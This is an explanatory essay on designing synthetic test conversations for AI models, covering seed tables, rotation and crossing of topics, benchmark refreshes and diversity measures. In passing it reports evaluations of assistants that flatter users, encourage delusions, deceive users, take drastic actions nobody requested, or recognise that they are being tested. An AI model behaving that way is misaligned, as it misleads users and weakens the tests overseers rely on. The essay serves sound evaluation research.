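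In Tavakoli and colleagues' method, people chose the domains, GPT-4.1 proposed titles and subtopics, and people removed titles that were too similar. This kind of editing catches duplicates well, but reviewers can easily overlook topics that are missing from the list. All 18 coding titles are about making something new, such as a weather app or a multiplayer game, and none is about taking over a system that a colleague left behind. The three legal titles cover a US green card, a will and a patent, but no dispute with a landlord or an employer.

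Shen and colleagues took their topics from earlier benchmarks and from an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT. Borrowing from other benchmarks saves work but carries over their gaps. Email drafts, memos, customer service and book outlines appear in both *EvolMem* and *MultiChallenge*, one of the benchmarks they surveyed. Usage data is better evidence of what people ask for, but it covers only what they already ask a chatbot. It misses, for example, medical questions from people who don't trust a chatbot with them. Summary reports also use broad categories, so a builder still has to invent the specific situations.

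Questions from public forums could supply some of those situations in people's own words, confusion included. But people often post after a quick search has failed, so easy questions would be rare, as would problems too embarrassing or confidential to publish. Experts miss different situations. A dietitian would probably think of kidney disease, but might describe it as a clinician would and forget the user who only remembers being told to avoid bananas.

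A builder can also try to correct a known bias with a rule. In *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation in Language Model Training*, Subramanian and Verma (2025) build each seed from a country, writing guidance and a scenario from a curated database of business scenarios. Their prompts exclude locations in the United States to reduce geographic bias. This rule should increase the number of countries represented, but a benchmark built this way would have no users dealing with American tax or health insurance. A second step adds at least four complications, so a simple refund might come to involve fraud detection, privacy law and several payment systems. Subramanian and Verma also require changes such as replacing words with synonyms and reordering phrases, which vary the wording but not the situation.

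Some differences between conversations are hard to put in a table of topics. For Audio MultiChallenge, a spoken version of the benchmark, Scale AI used recordings of people, with hesitations, interruptions and background noise. A topic row such as "Travel destination" doesn't prompt a generator to include any of these.

### How fine a subtopic should be

Subtopics have no standard size. BEAM has one title for all special diets and allergies, while *MultiChallenge* has a row for dietary restrictions and others for favourite cuisines and disliked tastes. Many of the lines Srinivas and colleagues used each describe a complete scenario.

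A row is too broad if it lets the generator fall back on its usual choices. Inference memory has about three conversations per row. With the invented probabilities from the earlier cooking example (50% nut allergy, 30% gluten intolerance, 15% vegan), there is an 86% chance that three conversations about dietary restrictions would involve only these restrictions.

One way to decide whether to split a row is to ask whether its cases require different things from the assistant. A recipe for someone with a nut allergy has to leave out certain ingredients, while someone with kidney disease may need to limit salt and potassium across a whole day's meals. These cases belong in separate rows because an assistant could handle the allergy correctly and still give bad advice to the person with kidney disease. Almond and walnut allergies can share a row because the same mistake would cause the assistant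 to fail in both cases.

By this standard, some *MultiChallenge* rows are too close together. Version editing has separate rows for CVs and CV summaries, for instruction manuals and user manuals, and for surveys and customer surveys, but only one row for all computer code. If each row produced the same number of conversations, CVs would get twice as many as code.

Examples inside a row can also narrow the range of conversations it produces. The row for dietary restrictions mentions a nut allergy, and another row, about personal relationships, quotes a user whose girlfriend has one. Whatever the row, the planner also receives a description of inference memory that includes a girlfriend with a nut allergy. The conversation that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues chose to illustrate inference memory is about a girlfriend with a nut allergy too. Nobody has tested whether the examples caused this, but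 a builder could easily avoid the risk by leaving them out or using different ones each time.

Rows can also be too specific. A complete scenario, such as the chest X-ray, works well for one conversation, but using it 20 times would probably produce 20 similar conversations. A row used for many conversations needs to leave some details for other columns to supply, such as the occasion, the user's mood or the severity of the problem. Too much detail can also pull a conversation away from its purpose. Srinivas and colleagues found that very specific personas from PersonaHub, the collection that *MultiChallenge* uses, tended to lead conversations into irrelevant biography, so they wrote plainer ones.

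Each extra column multiplies the editing work. Combining the 12 instruction-retention behaviours with ten subjects gives 120 cells, and editing one conversation for each would take about 147 hours at the *MultiChallenge* rate. A builder with less time could start with the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as an instruction to answer only yes or no in a conversation about medication.

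## How are seeds rotated, and what does each rule guarantee?

With the same seed table and the same budget, one rotation rule can use every subtopic while another skips a third of them.

### Random draws and shuffled passes

The simplest rule picks a row at random for each conversation and ignores earlier picks. A builder might apply it to the version-editing list from *MultiChallenge*, which has 39 subtopics, to generate 41 conversations, as many as the benchmark has for that skill. Each draw has a 38/39 chance of missing a given row, so the chance that all 41 draws miss it is (38/39)⁴¹, or about 34%. Adding up this chance for every row gives the expected number of unused rows. For K rows and n conversations, it is:

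K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ = 39 × (38/39)⁴¹ ≈ 13.4

About 13 subtopics would have no conversation, while about 11 would have two or more. Generating more conversations is an inefficient way to fill the gaps. With 78 conversations, about five subtopics would still be missing, and covering all of them takes 166 on average.

A shuffled pass avoids the problem. The program puts the 39 rows in random order, uses each one once, then shuffles them again for the next pass. In a run of 41 conversations, the first 39 use every row and the last two repeat two of them. The number of times any two rows have been used never differs by more than one, however long the run.

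Going through the table from top to bottom gives the same guarantee for a complete pass, but not for a run that stops early. The first 19 rows of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' version-editing list cover technical documents, general writing, communication, design and planning. A builder who ran out of money after those rows would have no conversations about CVs, study plans or surveys. If the list is shuffled, its first 19 rows are a random sample of the whole table.

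Some programs draw a topic first and then one of its subtopics, which makes subtopics of smaller topics more likely to be drawn. Most version-editing topics have four subtopics, but communication has only three. With ten topics, the chance of drawing email drafts, a communication subtopic, is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1 in 30, while the chance of drawing budgets, from a topic with four, is 1 in 40. The difference would be larger in BEAM, which has 18 titles about coding and two about philosophy. Drawing the domain first would make each philosophy title nine times as likely as each coding title. This may be what the builder wants if philosophy as a whole should count as much as coding, but it's a mistake if the results are meant to treat all titles equally.

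These guarantees apply only to the seeds that enter the generator. If a later filter rejects half of the conversations from a single pass, half of the rows end up unused. *MultiChallenge* applies such a filter when it discards conversations without a failure. To keep the guarantee, the program has to retry each rejected row until it produces an acceptable conversation, or record that it can't.

### Rotating several lists at once

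Most builders combine a topic with something else, such as a persona. An easy mistake is to move both lists forward by one for each conversation and start each list again when it runs out. With 12 topics and 8 personas, there are 96 possible pairs. But after 24 conversations both lists are back at the beginning together, and the same 24 pairs repeat for as long as the program runs:

| Topics | Only ever paired with personas |
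|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 1, 5 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 2, 6 |
| 3, 7, 11 | 3, 7 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 4, 8 |

The number of different pairs is the lowest common multiple of the two lengths, which equals the number of possible pairs divided by the lengths' greatest common factor (here, 96/4 = 24).

This error is hard to notice because the usual counts are even. After 96 conversations, every topic has appeared eight times and every persona twelve times. But if the personas alternate between beginners and experienced cooks, only beginners raise the odd-numbered topics. If an assistant does badly on those topics, you can't tell from the scores whether it is bad at the topics or bad at helping beginners.

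One fix is to use list lengths with no common factor. Dropping one persona leaves 12 topics and 7 personas, and the program then reaches all 84 pairs before repeating any. Adding a persona instead gives lengths of 12 and 9, which share a factor of 3, so only 36 of 108 pairs occur. With three or more lists, no two lengths may share a factor. Adding a row to a list later can bring the problem back without any error message.

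Full crossing is safer because it uses every pair. The program lists all 96 pairs, shuffles them and goes through the list once. Drawing 96 pairs independently would leave about 35 unused, by the same formula as before.

Full crossing guarantees that every pair appears only if the builder runs the whole list. The first 24 pairs of a shuffled list of 96 leave out one of the 12 topics on average. For a short run, it may be better to shuffle topics and personas separately, and reshuffle each list whenever it runs out. Then 24 conversations use every topic twice and every persona three times, paired at random. However, no particular pair is certain to appear, and about a third of the pairs would still be missing after 96 conversations. This is acceptable for reporting a score per topic, but not for claims about how particular topics and personas interact.

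### Full crossing in FIGS

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) used full crossing to build a benchmark of 500 scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In each scenario, a simulated user sends five messages to try to make the assistant give way. A judge model scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which is whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings and choices without exaggerating or overriding them, so an assistant can lose points for being cold as well as for giving in.

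The sycophancy part has three columns:

- Seven rules say what the assistant should do, such as holding a supported position under pressure, changing it when new evidence appears, and keeping praise proportionate.
- Six domains cover areas of life, such as work, intimate relationships, and health, finance and law.
- Three severity levels set the stakes and how hard the user pushes. At low severity there is at most about $25 at stake, and the user accepts correction calmly. At high severity the user presses repeatedly over something like a legal liability or more than $1,000.

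Crossing the seven rules with the domains and levels gives 7 × 6 × 3 = 126 cells. Each cell has three scenarios, which makes 378, and 12 more from randomly chosen cells bring the total to 390. The validation part crosses three rules with the same domains and levels, which gives 54 cells. Each of these has two scenarios, and two random extras bring the total to 110.

Because severity levels, domains and rules are crossed, each severity level has the same mix of rules and domains, apart from the few random extras. If assistants fail more often at high severity, it can't be because more of those scenarios are about health. Each severity level has 126 crossed scenarios, each domain 63 and each rule 54, which is enough for rough comparisons. Each combination of severity level, domain and rule has only three, so its failure rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

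Crossing gives each domain exactly 81 scenarios across the two parts of the benchmark. Without crossing, the domains quickly become unbalanced. Of the 14 random extras, five are in beliefs, culture and society, and none are in family, friends and social life.

Crossing can separate two effects only if they have separate columns. Severity in *FIGS* combines the stakes with the user's persistence, so a higher failure rate at high severity could come from either. Separating them would require a column for each, with some persistent users who have little to lose and some calm users who have a lot to lose. A cell's label also doesn't guarantee that the conversation brings out the intended failure. The crossed set has 54 scenarios aimed at the rule about changing position when evidence appears, yet the judge recorded no breach of it in the main evaluation. The assistants may be good at following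 this rule, or the scenarios may not test it hard enough, and it isn't possible to tell which from a table of counts.

Each scenario also gets a conversation archetype, a one-line sketch of how the pressure develops. There are 13 for sycophancy, including a user who keeps resubmitting work with few changes and one who passes on someone else's opinion. The validation part has six. Pulipaka and colleagues sampled the archetypes instead of crossing them. Crossing would have raised the number of sycophancy cells from 126 to 1,638. They treat the archetypes as loose inspiration, and finished scenarios often blend several or depart from them.

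The remaining seed is a real question from a public forum. For each scenario, a program picks one of up to eight sources with equal probability, then picks a post in the scenario's domain from that source. The same two-step draw gives subtopics unequal weight, but here it is deliberate, because it keeps the largest forum from supplying most of the seeds. The program avoids repeating posts within a run but doesn't check across runs, so the 500 scenarios come from 454 different posts. The generator invents new people and facts each time, so two scenarios from the same post needn't be alike.

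Gemini 3.8 Flash uses these seeds to write a user profile and a plan for the five messages, then criticises and revises them over five rounds. The simulated user tests the plan on an assistant that isn't part of the evaluation. An auditing model checks that the user sounds human and that the assistant had a real chance to fail, and it can revise the plan or trigger another test. A last step adds names, figures and other details so that repeated runs keep to the same situation.

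Pulipaka and colleagues did all this twice for each of the 500 places in the benchmark, using different forum posts. They then kept the scenario on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed, or picked one at random if it failed on both or neither. Choosing within each place lets them select for difficulty without leaving any cell empty, but it shifts the content of the cells towards situations that this model handles badly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the eight models they evaluated. They acknowledge that its failure rates may be somewhat inflated, although those rates were in the middle of the range.

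### When there are too many combinations

Full crossing quickly becomes impractical. After Stolte and Fetzer merge the values in their medical form into clinically sensible groups, such as three age brackets, about 1.21 × 10¹² profiles remain. Even at a tenth of a cent per conversation, covering each profile once would cost more than a billion dollars.

A builder in this position has to decide which combinations matter most. *OmniVChat* (2026), which generates spoken and visual dialogues, gives each combination a weight and draws a batch without replacement. Combinations with higher weights are more likely to appear, none can appear twice in a batch, and a weight of zero excludes a combination. In a cooking benchmark, zero weights could rule out a vegan who wants to roast a leg of lamb for herself. But the program has to go through every combination to assign the weights. Five columns with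 ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and ten such columns give ten billion.

Quotas are easier to manage. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, bases its quotas on how often each scenario occurs in real conversations. Every scenario gets at least 30 of the 1,000 examples, and the rest are divided in proportion to the square root of each scenario's real share. A scenario 64 times as common as another therefore gets only eight times as many of the remaining places. This gives rare scenarios enough examples for a usable score, while common ones still get more. Where the real conversations don't supply a needed combination, the builders create a persona for it.

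The average score over such a set doesn't describe typical use, because rare situations count for more than they do in reality. A builder can correct for this by weighting each scenario's score by its share of real use. But if sampling by real shares leaves a rare scenario without any examples, weighting can't correct for that, because there is no score to weight.

### Rules that respond to earlier output

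Every rule so far sets the seeds without using the generator's output, so its guarantee holds even if the generator writes nearly the same conversation for two different seeds. Adaptive rules use earlier output to adjust later generation.

In *MedSynth*, Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) used such a rule to generate over 10,000 pairs of medical dialogues and notes for training. They took about 2,000 of the most common diagnosis codes in US insurance claims and generated five pairs for each, so that a few very common conditions wouldn't dominate. Before writing a note, GPT-4o describes the case using 13 variables. A judge, also GPT-4o, rejects the case unless at least four of the 13 differ from the cases already approved for the same code. It also checks whether the case is medically accurate and plausible. The judge returns rejected cases with suggestions, and the loop continues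 until enough cases pass.

Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues chose a threshold of four differing variables by trial, as a compromise between variety and the amount of computing needed. A higher threshold means more rejected cases, and each new case must differ from a growing number of approved ones. The guarantee is modest, because two patients with the same diagnosis may still match on nine of the 13 variables. The rule compares cases only within a diagnosis code, so nearly the same patient could appear with many different diseases. A language model decides what counts as different, and it might accept "mild headache" and "slight headache" as two values.

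The choice of variables also affects how much the conversations differ. Two professionals rated 26 candidate variables by their importance to a good medical note, and the researchers kept the top 11 and added two. A variable can be essential to a note without making conversations very different. The patient's way of talking may vary them more, even if it matters little to the note.

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) aims to steer the generator before it writes, so that fewer cases need replacing. Its system tests how human an assistant's conversation feels. It describes each planned conversation with a template of 14 fields, covering the context, the user, the conversation and what it should test. Many of the field values come from 1,767 real conversations between users and assistants.

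One model, the Diversity Agent, plans which values to use next, both to keep the values in each field about equally common and to fill gaps in coverage of the 18 qualities that the benchmark scores. Pursuing only one of these aims could undermine the other. For example, adding conversations that test whether an assistant notices a user's mood could fill a gap, but if the generator usually writes these about tired office workers, the benchmark would contain too many tired office workers.

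Another model then writes the conversation, and a critic can send it back up to three times. When the set is complete, the system checks how diverse and difficult it is and how well it separates four models of different ability. If any check fails, the system replaces or adjusts the weakest conversations, accepting a replacement only if no measure gets worse.

This loop can correct an imbalance that a fixed rule would never detect, but only in the fields it tracks. It can also remove conversations with unexpected but useful results. Lin and colleagues assume a ranking of the four models in advance and require the set to reproduce it fairly closely. A conversation in which a supposedly weaker model gives the better answer therefore counts against the set, even if it reveals a real weakness in the stronger one.

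### Showing the generator its earlier conversations

Another way to avoid repetition is to show the generator its earlier conversations. Including all of them would soon make the prompt too long, so some builders keep a small selection, called an example hub. *ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) updates the examples in the prompt with newly generated conversations, which the generator uses as models for the next one.

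*A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) adapts the idea but tells the generator not to repeat the examples. The conversations need varied interruptions and pauses as well as varied subjects, because they train voice systems that listen while they speak. For each of 42 kinds of speaking situation, the program keeps one hub for the structure of conversations and another for their meaning. It draws topics without replacement from a long list of important Wikipedia articles.

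A hub holds between 5 and 32 conversations, and its size grows with the square root of the number generated, so it holds ten after 100 conversations. Once the hub is full, the program finds the member that is closest to another member. A new conversation replaces that member if it is farther from its nearest neighbour in the hub than that member is from its own.

In a cooking set, a hub of five might hold conversations about a nut allergy, a shellfish allergy, diabetes, kosher cooking and a vegan child. The two allergy conversations are probably the closest pair. A new conversation about kidney disease is further from everything else, so it replaces one of the allergy conversations. Another nut-allergy conversation would be too close to the existing one to be added.

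The program keeps every conversation that passes its quality checks, even those left out of the hub, and uses the hub only to write future prompts. This avoids the growing number of rejections that a rule like *MedSynth*'s can cause. But hubs don't guarantee that conversations will differ, because a near-copy stays in the dataset if the generator ignores the instruction.

The experiments, with 45 conversations per condition, suggest that hubs help most with features that the seeds don't control. In conversations with amused speech and laughter, the generator wrote no interruptions without the structural hub and 46 with it. The hub for meaning had a smaller effect, because both conditions already had the same varied topics. It raised the number of different words by 20%, but the estimated number of effectively different conversations rose only from 9.4 to 9.7. With samples this small, that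 last gain could easily be chance, which is a less likely explanation for the 46 interruptions.

### Scenarios and variants in Bloom

*Bloom* has no topic table. The researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and language models do the rest in four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and any example transcripts, and explains what to measure and how the behaviour might show itself.
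2. In the ideation stage, a model writes the scenarios, including the situation, the simulated user and the assistant's instructions.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user, and any software tools the assistant tries to use, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its turn limit.
4. In the judgement stage, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

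A diversity setting controls what fraction of the scenarios are new ideas. Gupta and colleagues give the example of 50 conversations at a setting of 0.2. The model writes 50 × 0.2 = 10 scenarios, then four variants (altered versions) of each, for a total of 50. At 0.5, the same arithmetic gives 25 scenarios with one variant each.

Variants show whether a result depends on an incidental detail. If an assistant encourages a delusion when the user is called Martin but not when he is called Ahmed, testing only one version would be misleading. Variants also reduce breadth, since 50 conversations built on ten ideas cover at most ten basic situations. The setting controls only the number of scenarios, so which ones appear still depends on the ideation model's tendencies.

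When two variants of a scenario get different scores, the altered detail may not be the reason. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times without changing it, and separately ran ten scenarios in five versions each. In both tests, scores were stable when a scenario nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour, and varied most in between. A researcher would therefore have to run each variant of a borderline scenario several times to find out whether the altered detail affected the score.

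*Petri Bloom*, the newer version from Meridian Labs, replaces the diversity setting with named variations. One, called "noise", changes a small detail such as the user's name, and another adds emotional pressure. Applying each variation separately to five scenarios gives 15 conversations: five unchanged, five with noise and five with pressure. Every scenario appears in all three forms, so a researcher can compare each one with and without pressure. This is more informative than four unspecified changes, provided the model makes only the named change.

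### Freezing, refreshing or regenerating seeds between releases

When a benchmark gets a new release, the builder also has to decide whether to keep the seeds. Keeping them makes scores comparable over time, but published conversations can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the test. In its announcement of *Bloom*, Anthropic says evaluations become obsolete both because of this contamination and because models improve until the test is no longer informative.

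In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues fixed the 500 scenarios, including each user's plan and texting style, and always use the same model to play the user. That model has open weights, so later researchers can keep running it even if its developer stops offering it. Researchers can therefore test a new assistant next year on the same scenarios as today's. But the scenarios are public, and nothing in the design keeps a developer from training on them, by accident or on purpose.

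*Bloom* is designed to regenerate its scenarios, so memorising old ones is of little use. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, and found that the overall rates mostly varied little between sets. This supports comparing averages but not individual conversations, because two assistants with different scenarios haven't faced the same difficulties. With small sets, one assistant could do better just because its scenarios were easier.

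*Petri Bloom* saves its scenarios as files and replaces them only if the researcher explicitly asks. A researcher can therefore generate a new set for each round of testing and run every assistant on that same set. Scores are then directly comparable within a round, but not between rounds.

New scenarios also give only partial protection against leakage. Conversations from one generator tend to share a style, which a model could learn to recognise without having seen a particular scenario. Gupta and colleagues report that newer Claude models often recognised *Bloom*'s tests, and warn that this could get worse if such conversations enter training data. Publishing the seed table creates a similar risk, because a developer could use it to generate thousands of practice conversations.

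Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Battle After Another* that continually adding harder tests is too expensive because every model has to be retested. Their benchmark, EvolIF, instead gets harder within each conversation. It combines 541 topics, 12 groups of instructions and 500 user styles. At each turn, a program randomly continues the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and adds, changes or removes instructions. The conversation continues until the assistant has failed several times in a row, so better assistants get longer tests.

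This design deals with saturation better than with leakage. The 541 topics come from IFEval, a public benchmark from 2023, so they may well be in models' training data, although not in these combinations. The tested version also had only 150 conversations, though many more are possible. If the program draws one of the 500 styles independently for each conversation, about 370 styles never appear.

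Refreshing some of the seeds is a compromise between keeping them all and replacing them all. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and rewrote many of the old ones to make them more realistic. Anthropic warns that a model's scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour.

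For example, 20 of the 111 older seeds might give an assistant a chance to deceive the user. If it does so in half of them, its deception rate is 10 out of 111, or 9.0%. If none of the 70 new seeds offers such a chance, adding them lowers the rate to 10 out of 181, or 5.5%, so the assistant appears more honest even though its behavior hasn't changed.

Rewriting seeds can have the same effect. After the changes for realism, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that some models had probably missed the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and were surrounded by ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean either that a model behaved better or that it missed the opportunity.

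The most direct solution is to run the older assistants on the new release, if their providers still offer them. A builder can also keep an anchor set, a group of conversations that is the same in every release. An unchanged assistant might score 70% on the anchor set in both releases, while its score on the other conversations falls from 70% to 60%. In that case, the new conversations are probably harder. Lin and colleagues leave anchor sets for *GrowLoop* to future work, and have so far tested only one full round of updating the benchmark.

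An anchor set can also leak, and comparing scores on it with scores on new conversations from the same cells may reveal this. Suppose assistants released before the anchor set was published do equally well on both, while a newer one scores 85% on the anchor set and 70% on the new conversations. Training on the anchor set would be a likely explanation. Keeping the anchor set private reduces the risk, but then outsiders can't check it.

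Full crossing makes it easier to give several releases the same mix of rules, domains and severity levels. A builder with three conversations in each of 126 cells, as in *FIGS*, could publish one from each cell and hold the others back for two later releases. The three releases could still differ in difficulty, because two conversations in the same cell are rarely equally hard. The builder would have to run the same assistants on all three before publishing the first, to compare their difficulty.

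## How is the diversity of a finished set measured?

A builder can calculate how many different plans a seed table allows before generating any conversations. The program that Stolte and Fetzer wrote for their German clinical dialogues chooses among seven types of conversation, seven styles, nine patient profiles, three levels of health literacy, six structures and five settings, which gives 39,690 combinations. Pairing any of five clinician personas with any of eight patients raises the total to about 1.6 million. The medical form also allows roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ combinations of facts.

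The number of possible combinations is only an upper limit on variety. A set of 400 dialogues uses at most 400 of them, and some dialogues may differ in little more than one detail, such as the number of recent partners. The generator may also produce similar dialogues for different values of a setting. When Li and Gupta asked models for conversations at five levels of focus, levels 1 and 5 differed, but levels 2, 3 and 4 were hard to tell apart. Ten settings with five levels each allow about 9.8 million combinations, but only 59,049 if the generator treats the middle three levels as one in every setting.

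Stolte and Fetzer counted topic orderings more strictly. They drew 50,000 from their planner and treated two as different only if they differed in the number of topics or the order of the first five. This left about 3,800 distinct orderings. That figure is closer to what a reader would notice, but it's still a count of plans. The measures below are applied to the finished set, and which of two sets is rated more diverse can depend on the measure used.

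### Repeated words

The simplest measures look for repeated words:

- The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- N-gram diversity extends this to sequences. It adds up the share of distinct items among single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so its maximum is 4.
- Self-BLEU scores how many word sequences each text shares with the others. A higher score means less diversity.
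- The compression ratio is the size of all the texts in one file divided by the file's size after compression. Repetitive text compresses better, so a higher ratio also means less diversity.

None of these scores depends on what the words mean. The questions "My girlfriend has a nut allergy, what dessert can I make?" and "My girlfriend has kidney disease, what dessert can I make?" contain 21 words, 13 of them different, so their type-token ratio is 0.62. Replacing the second question with "Which pudding is safe for someone who reacts to almonds?" raises the ratio to 1, because none of the 21 words in the new pair repeats, even though only the original pair tests an assistant on two different problems.

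Text length also strongly affects diversity scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports an n-gram diversity of 2.64 for a sample of news articles averaging 452 words, and 3.04 for just the first three sentences of the same articles. Longer texts score lower because they have more chances to reuse common words and phrases. A builder who compares short conversations with long ones may therefore measure mostly length. Cutting all texts to the length of the shortest makes the scores comparable, but ignores everything after the cut, which in a test conversation may include the request that matters.

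These scores are still worth calculating because they take little compute and are good at exposing templates. If 80 of 200 simulated users open with "I hope you can help me with something", a search for repeated sequences will find it.

### Evenness across labels

If each conversation has a label, such as its topic, a builder can measure how evenly the set is spread over the labels. The usual measure is entropy, which the comparison of business topics by Li and Gupta also used. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (all conversations have the same label) to 1 (all labels are equally common). For K labels with shares p₁ to p_K, it is:

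H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose 70% of a cooking set is about nut allergies, and diabetes, kosher cooking and vegan food make up 10% each. With logarithms to base 2, nut allergies contribute 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.36 to the entropy, and each other topic contributes 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33. The total is 1.36. The largest possible value for four topics is log₂ 4 = 2, so the normalised entropy is 1.36 / 2 = 0.68. An entropy of 1.36 is equivalent to having about 2.6 equally common topics, since 2^1.36 ≈ 2.6.

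The result depends on which labels the builder counts. If the benchmark was supposed to have ten topics and six never appeared, the largest possible entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32, and the same set scores 0.41. A program that builds its list of topics from the finished conversations will report 0.68, because it has no record of the missing six. (Whether the list of ten was itself complete is a question of coverage, which needs other methods.)

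Lin and colleagues use normalised entropy to steer generation in *GrowLoop*. Anything they track that scores below 0.85 counts as under-represented, and the system targets it in the next round. Their final set of 500 conversations averaged 0.97 across four features: the scenario's domain, the trap it contains for the assistant, the type of cognitive challenge and the persona. The average was 0.60 with all the feedback mechanisms switched off, and monitoring diversity between batches was enough on its own to raise it to 0.95.

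A set can pass the 0.85 threshold while leaving out seven of 20 scenario domains. If it used the other 13 equally, its normalised entropy would be log 13 / log 20, or 0.86. Lin and colleagues also require a composite diversity score of at least 55 out of 100, and their set scored 72.3. They describe this score in one place as a composite of normalised entropies and in another as the average of eight subscores that take account of how many categories appear, how concentrated the set is and the chance that two randomly chosen conversations have different labels. The second version would be more likely to detect the seven missing domains.

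Both checks use the fields of the plan from which the generator writes each conversation. If the plan specifies a cheerful retired sailor but the generator writes its usual tired office worker, the entropy doesn't change. A builder can find out how often this happens by having someone label the finished conversations without seeing the plans. Li and Gupta similarly gave human judges and a language model only the transcripts and asked them to infer the settings.

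Even accurate labels describe only the features that somebody chose to label. Gupta and colleagues had four models write political questions for testing chatbots. All four spread their questions fairly evenly over the topics, so the entropy of the topics would have been high for each model. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 strongly favoured questions asking for an opinion, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 strongly favoured questions about policy, and none of the four wrote many about culture.

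If there are no labels, a program can sort similar texts into groups and calculate the entropy of the group sizes. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) does this for user requests, and separately for the values those requests ask an agent to enter into its tools. This saves a lot of work, but the result depends on how finely the program divides the texts.

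### Average similarity of meaning

To compare meanings without labels, builders use embeddings, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces from texts. Each list can be treated as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two arrows a and b is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The most common measure of a set's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of texts.

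Very different sets can have the same average distance between conversations. Suppose a set of 100 conversations consists of two unrelated conversations, each copied 50 times. Of its 4,950 pairs, 2,500 join unrelated conversations and have a distance of 1, while the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.51. A set with 70 copies of one conversation and 30 others that are unrelated to it and to one another also has a mean of 0.51, but it contains 31 different conversations instead of two.

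Averaging each conversation's distance to its nearest neighbour distinguishes the two sets. The first scores 0, because every conversation has an exact copy, and the second scores 0.30. This version, known as the Chamfer distance, helps find near-copies, but a set of 100 different conversations that each appeared twice would also score 0.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They split diversity into three components: how many categories a set contains, how evenly it is spread over them, and how much the categories differ from one another. For each component, they built series of five datasets in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. No measure responded to just one component. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the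 correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Su and colleagues advise against using it.

Their advice may not carry over fully to test conversations, because they used single sentences and their results varied with the embedding model. With one alternative model, mean distance tracked the number of categories and their evenness reasonably well.

The embedding model also determines which kinds of difference are measured. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the mean distances were almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With one trained on writing style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. So a benchmark whose simulated users all write in the same voice could look as varied as real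 chats if its builder measured only meaning.

Embedding scores can also rank sets differently from topic counts. In the business dialogues by Li and Gupta, o4-mini covered 154 topics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 111, but the embedding diversity of o4-mini's dialogues was slightly lower, at 0.283 against 0.291. Many of the extra topics may have been closely related.

### The effective number of conversations or directions

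Some measures turn the similarities into an effective number, which is easier to picture than an average distance. The Vendi Score estimates how many completely different texts would be as diverse as the set. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between all m texts, divided by m. Standard linear algebra breaks this table down into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives its share of the total. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

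Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of ten conversations scores 1 if they are all identical and 10 if they are all unrelated. Of the two imaginary sets with the same mean distance, the one with two distinct conversations scores 2. The one with 31 scores only 5.1 because a single conversation makes up 70% of the set.

A Vendi Score means little by itself. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data for AI agents, notes that a set reaches the maximum score only if its items have zero similarity to one another. Conversations about cooking always have something in common, so 200 thoroughly different ones would score well below the maximum of 200. The score also depends on the embedding model, which is why *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same one. A score of 40 is informative next to a score of 25 for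 another set of the same size, measured with the same embedding model.

Graph Entropy, the measure that did best overall in the tests by Su, Wegmann and colleagues, is even harder to interpret. It measures how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread, and adds up the results. In *emb-diversity*, 1,000 lines of news scored 6,898, and 1,000 lines drawn from news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube scored 6,902. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203 on the same texts.

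The participation ratio answers a slightly different question: in how many independent ways do the conversations vary? Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variation, and so on. Here each eigenvalue λ is the amount of variation (the variance) along one direction, and the ratio is:

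(Σλ)² / Σλ²

With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36 / 18 = 2. The embeddings vary in three directions, but these count as only two because most of the variation lies in one of them. If the eigenvalues were 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be 36 / 12 = 3, and if all the variation lay in one direction, it would be 1.

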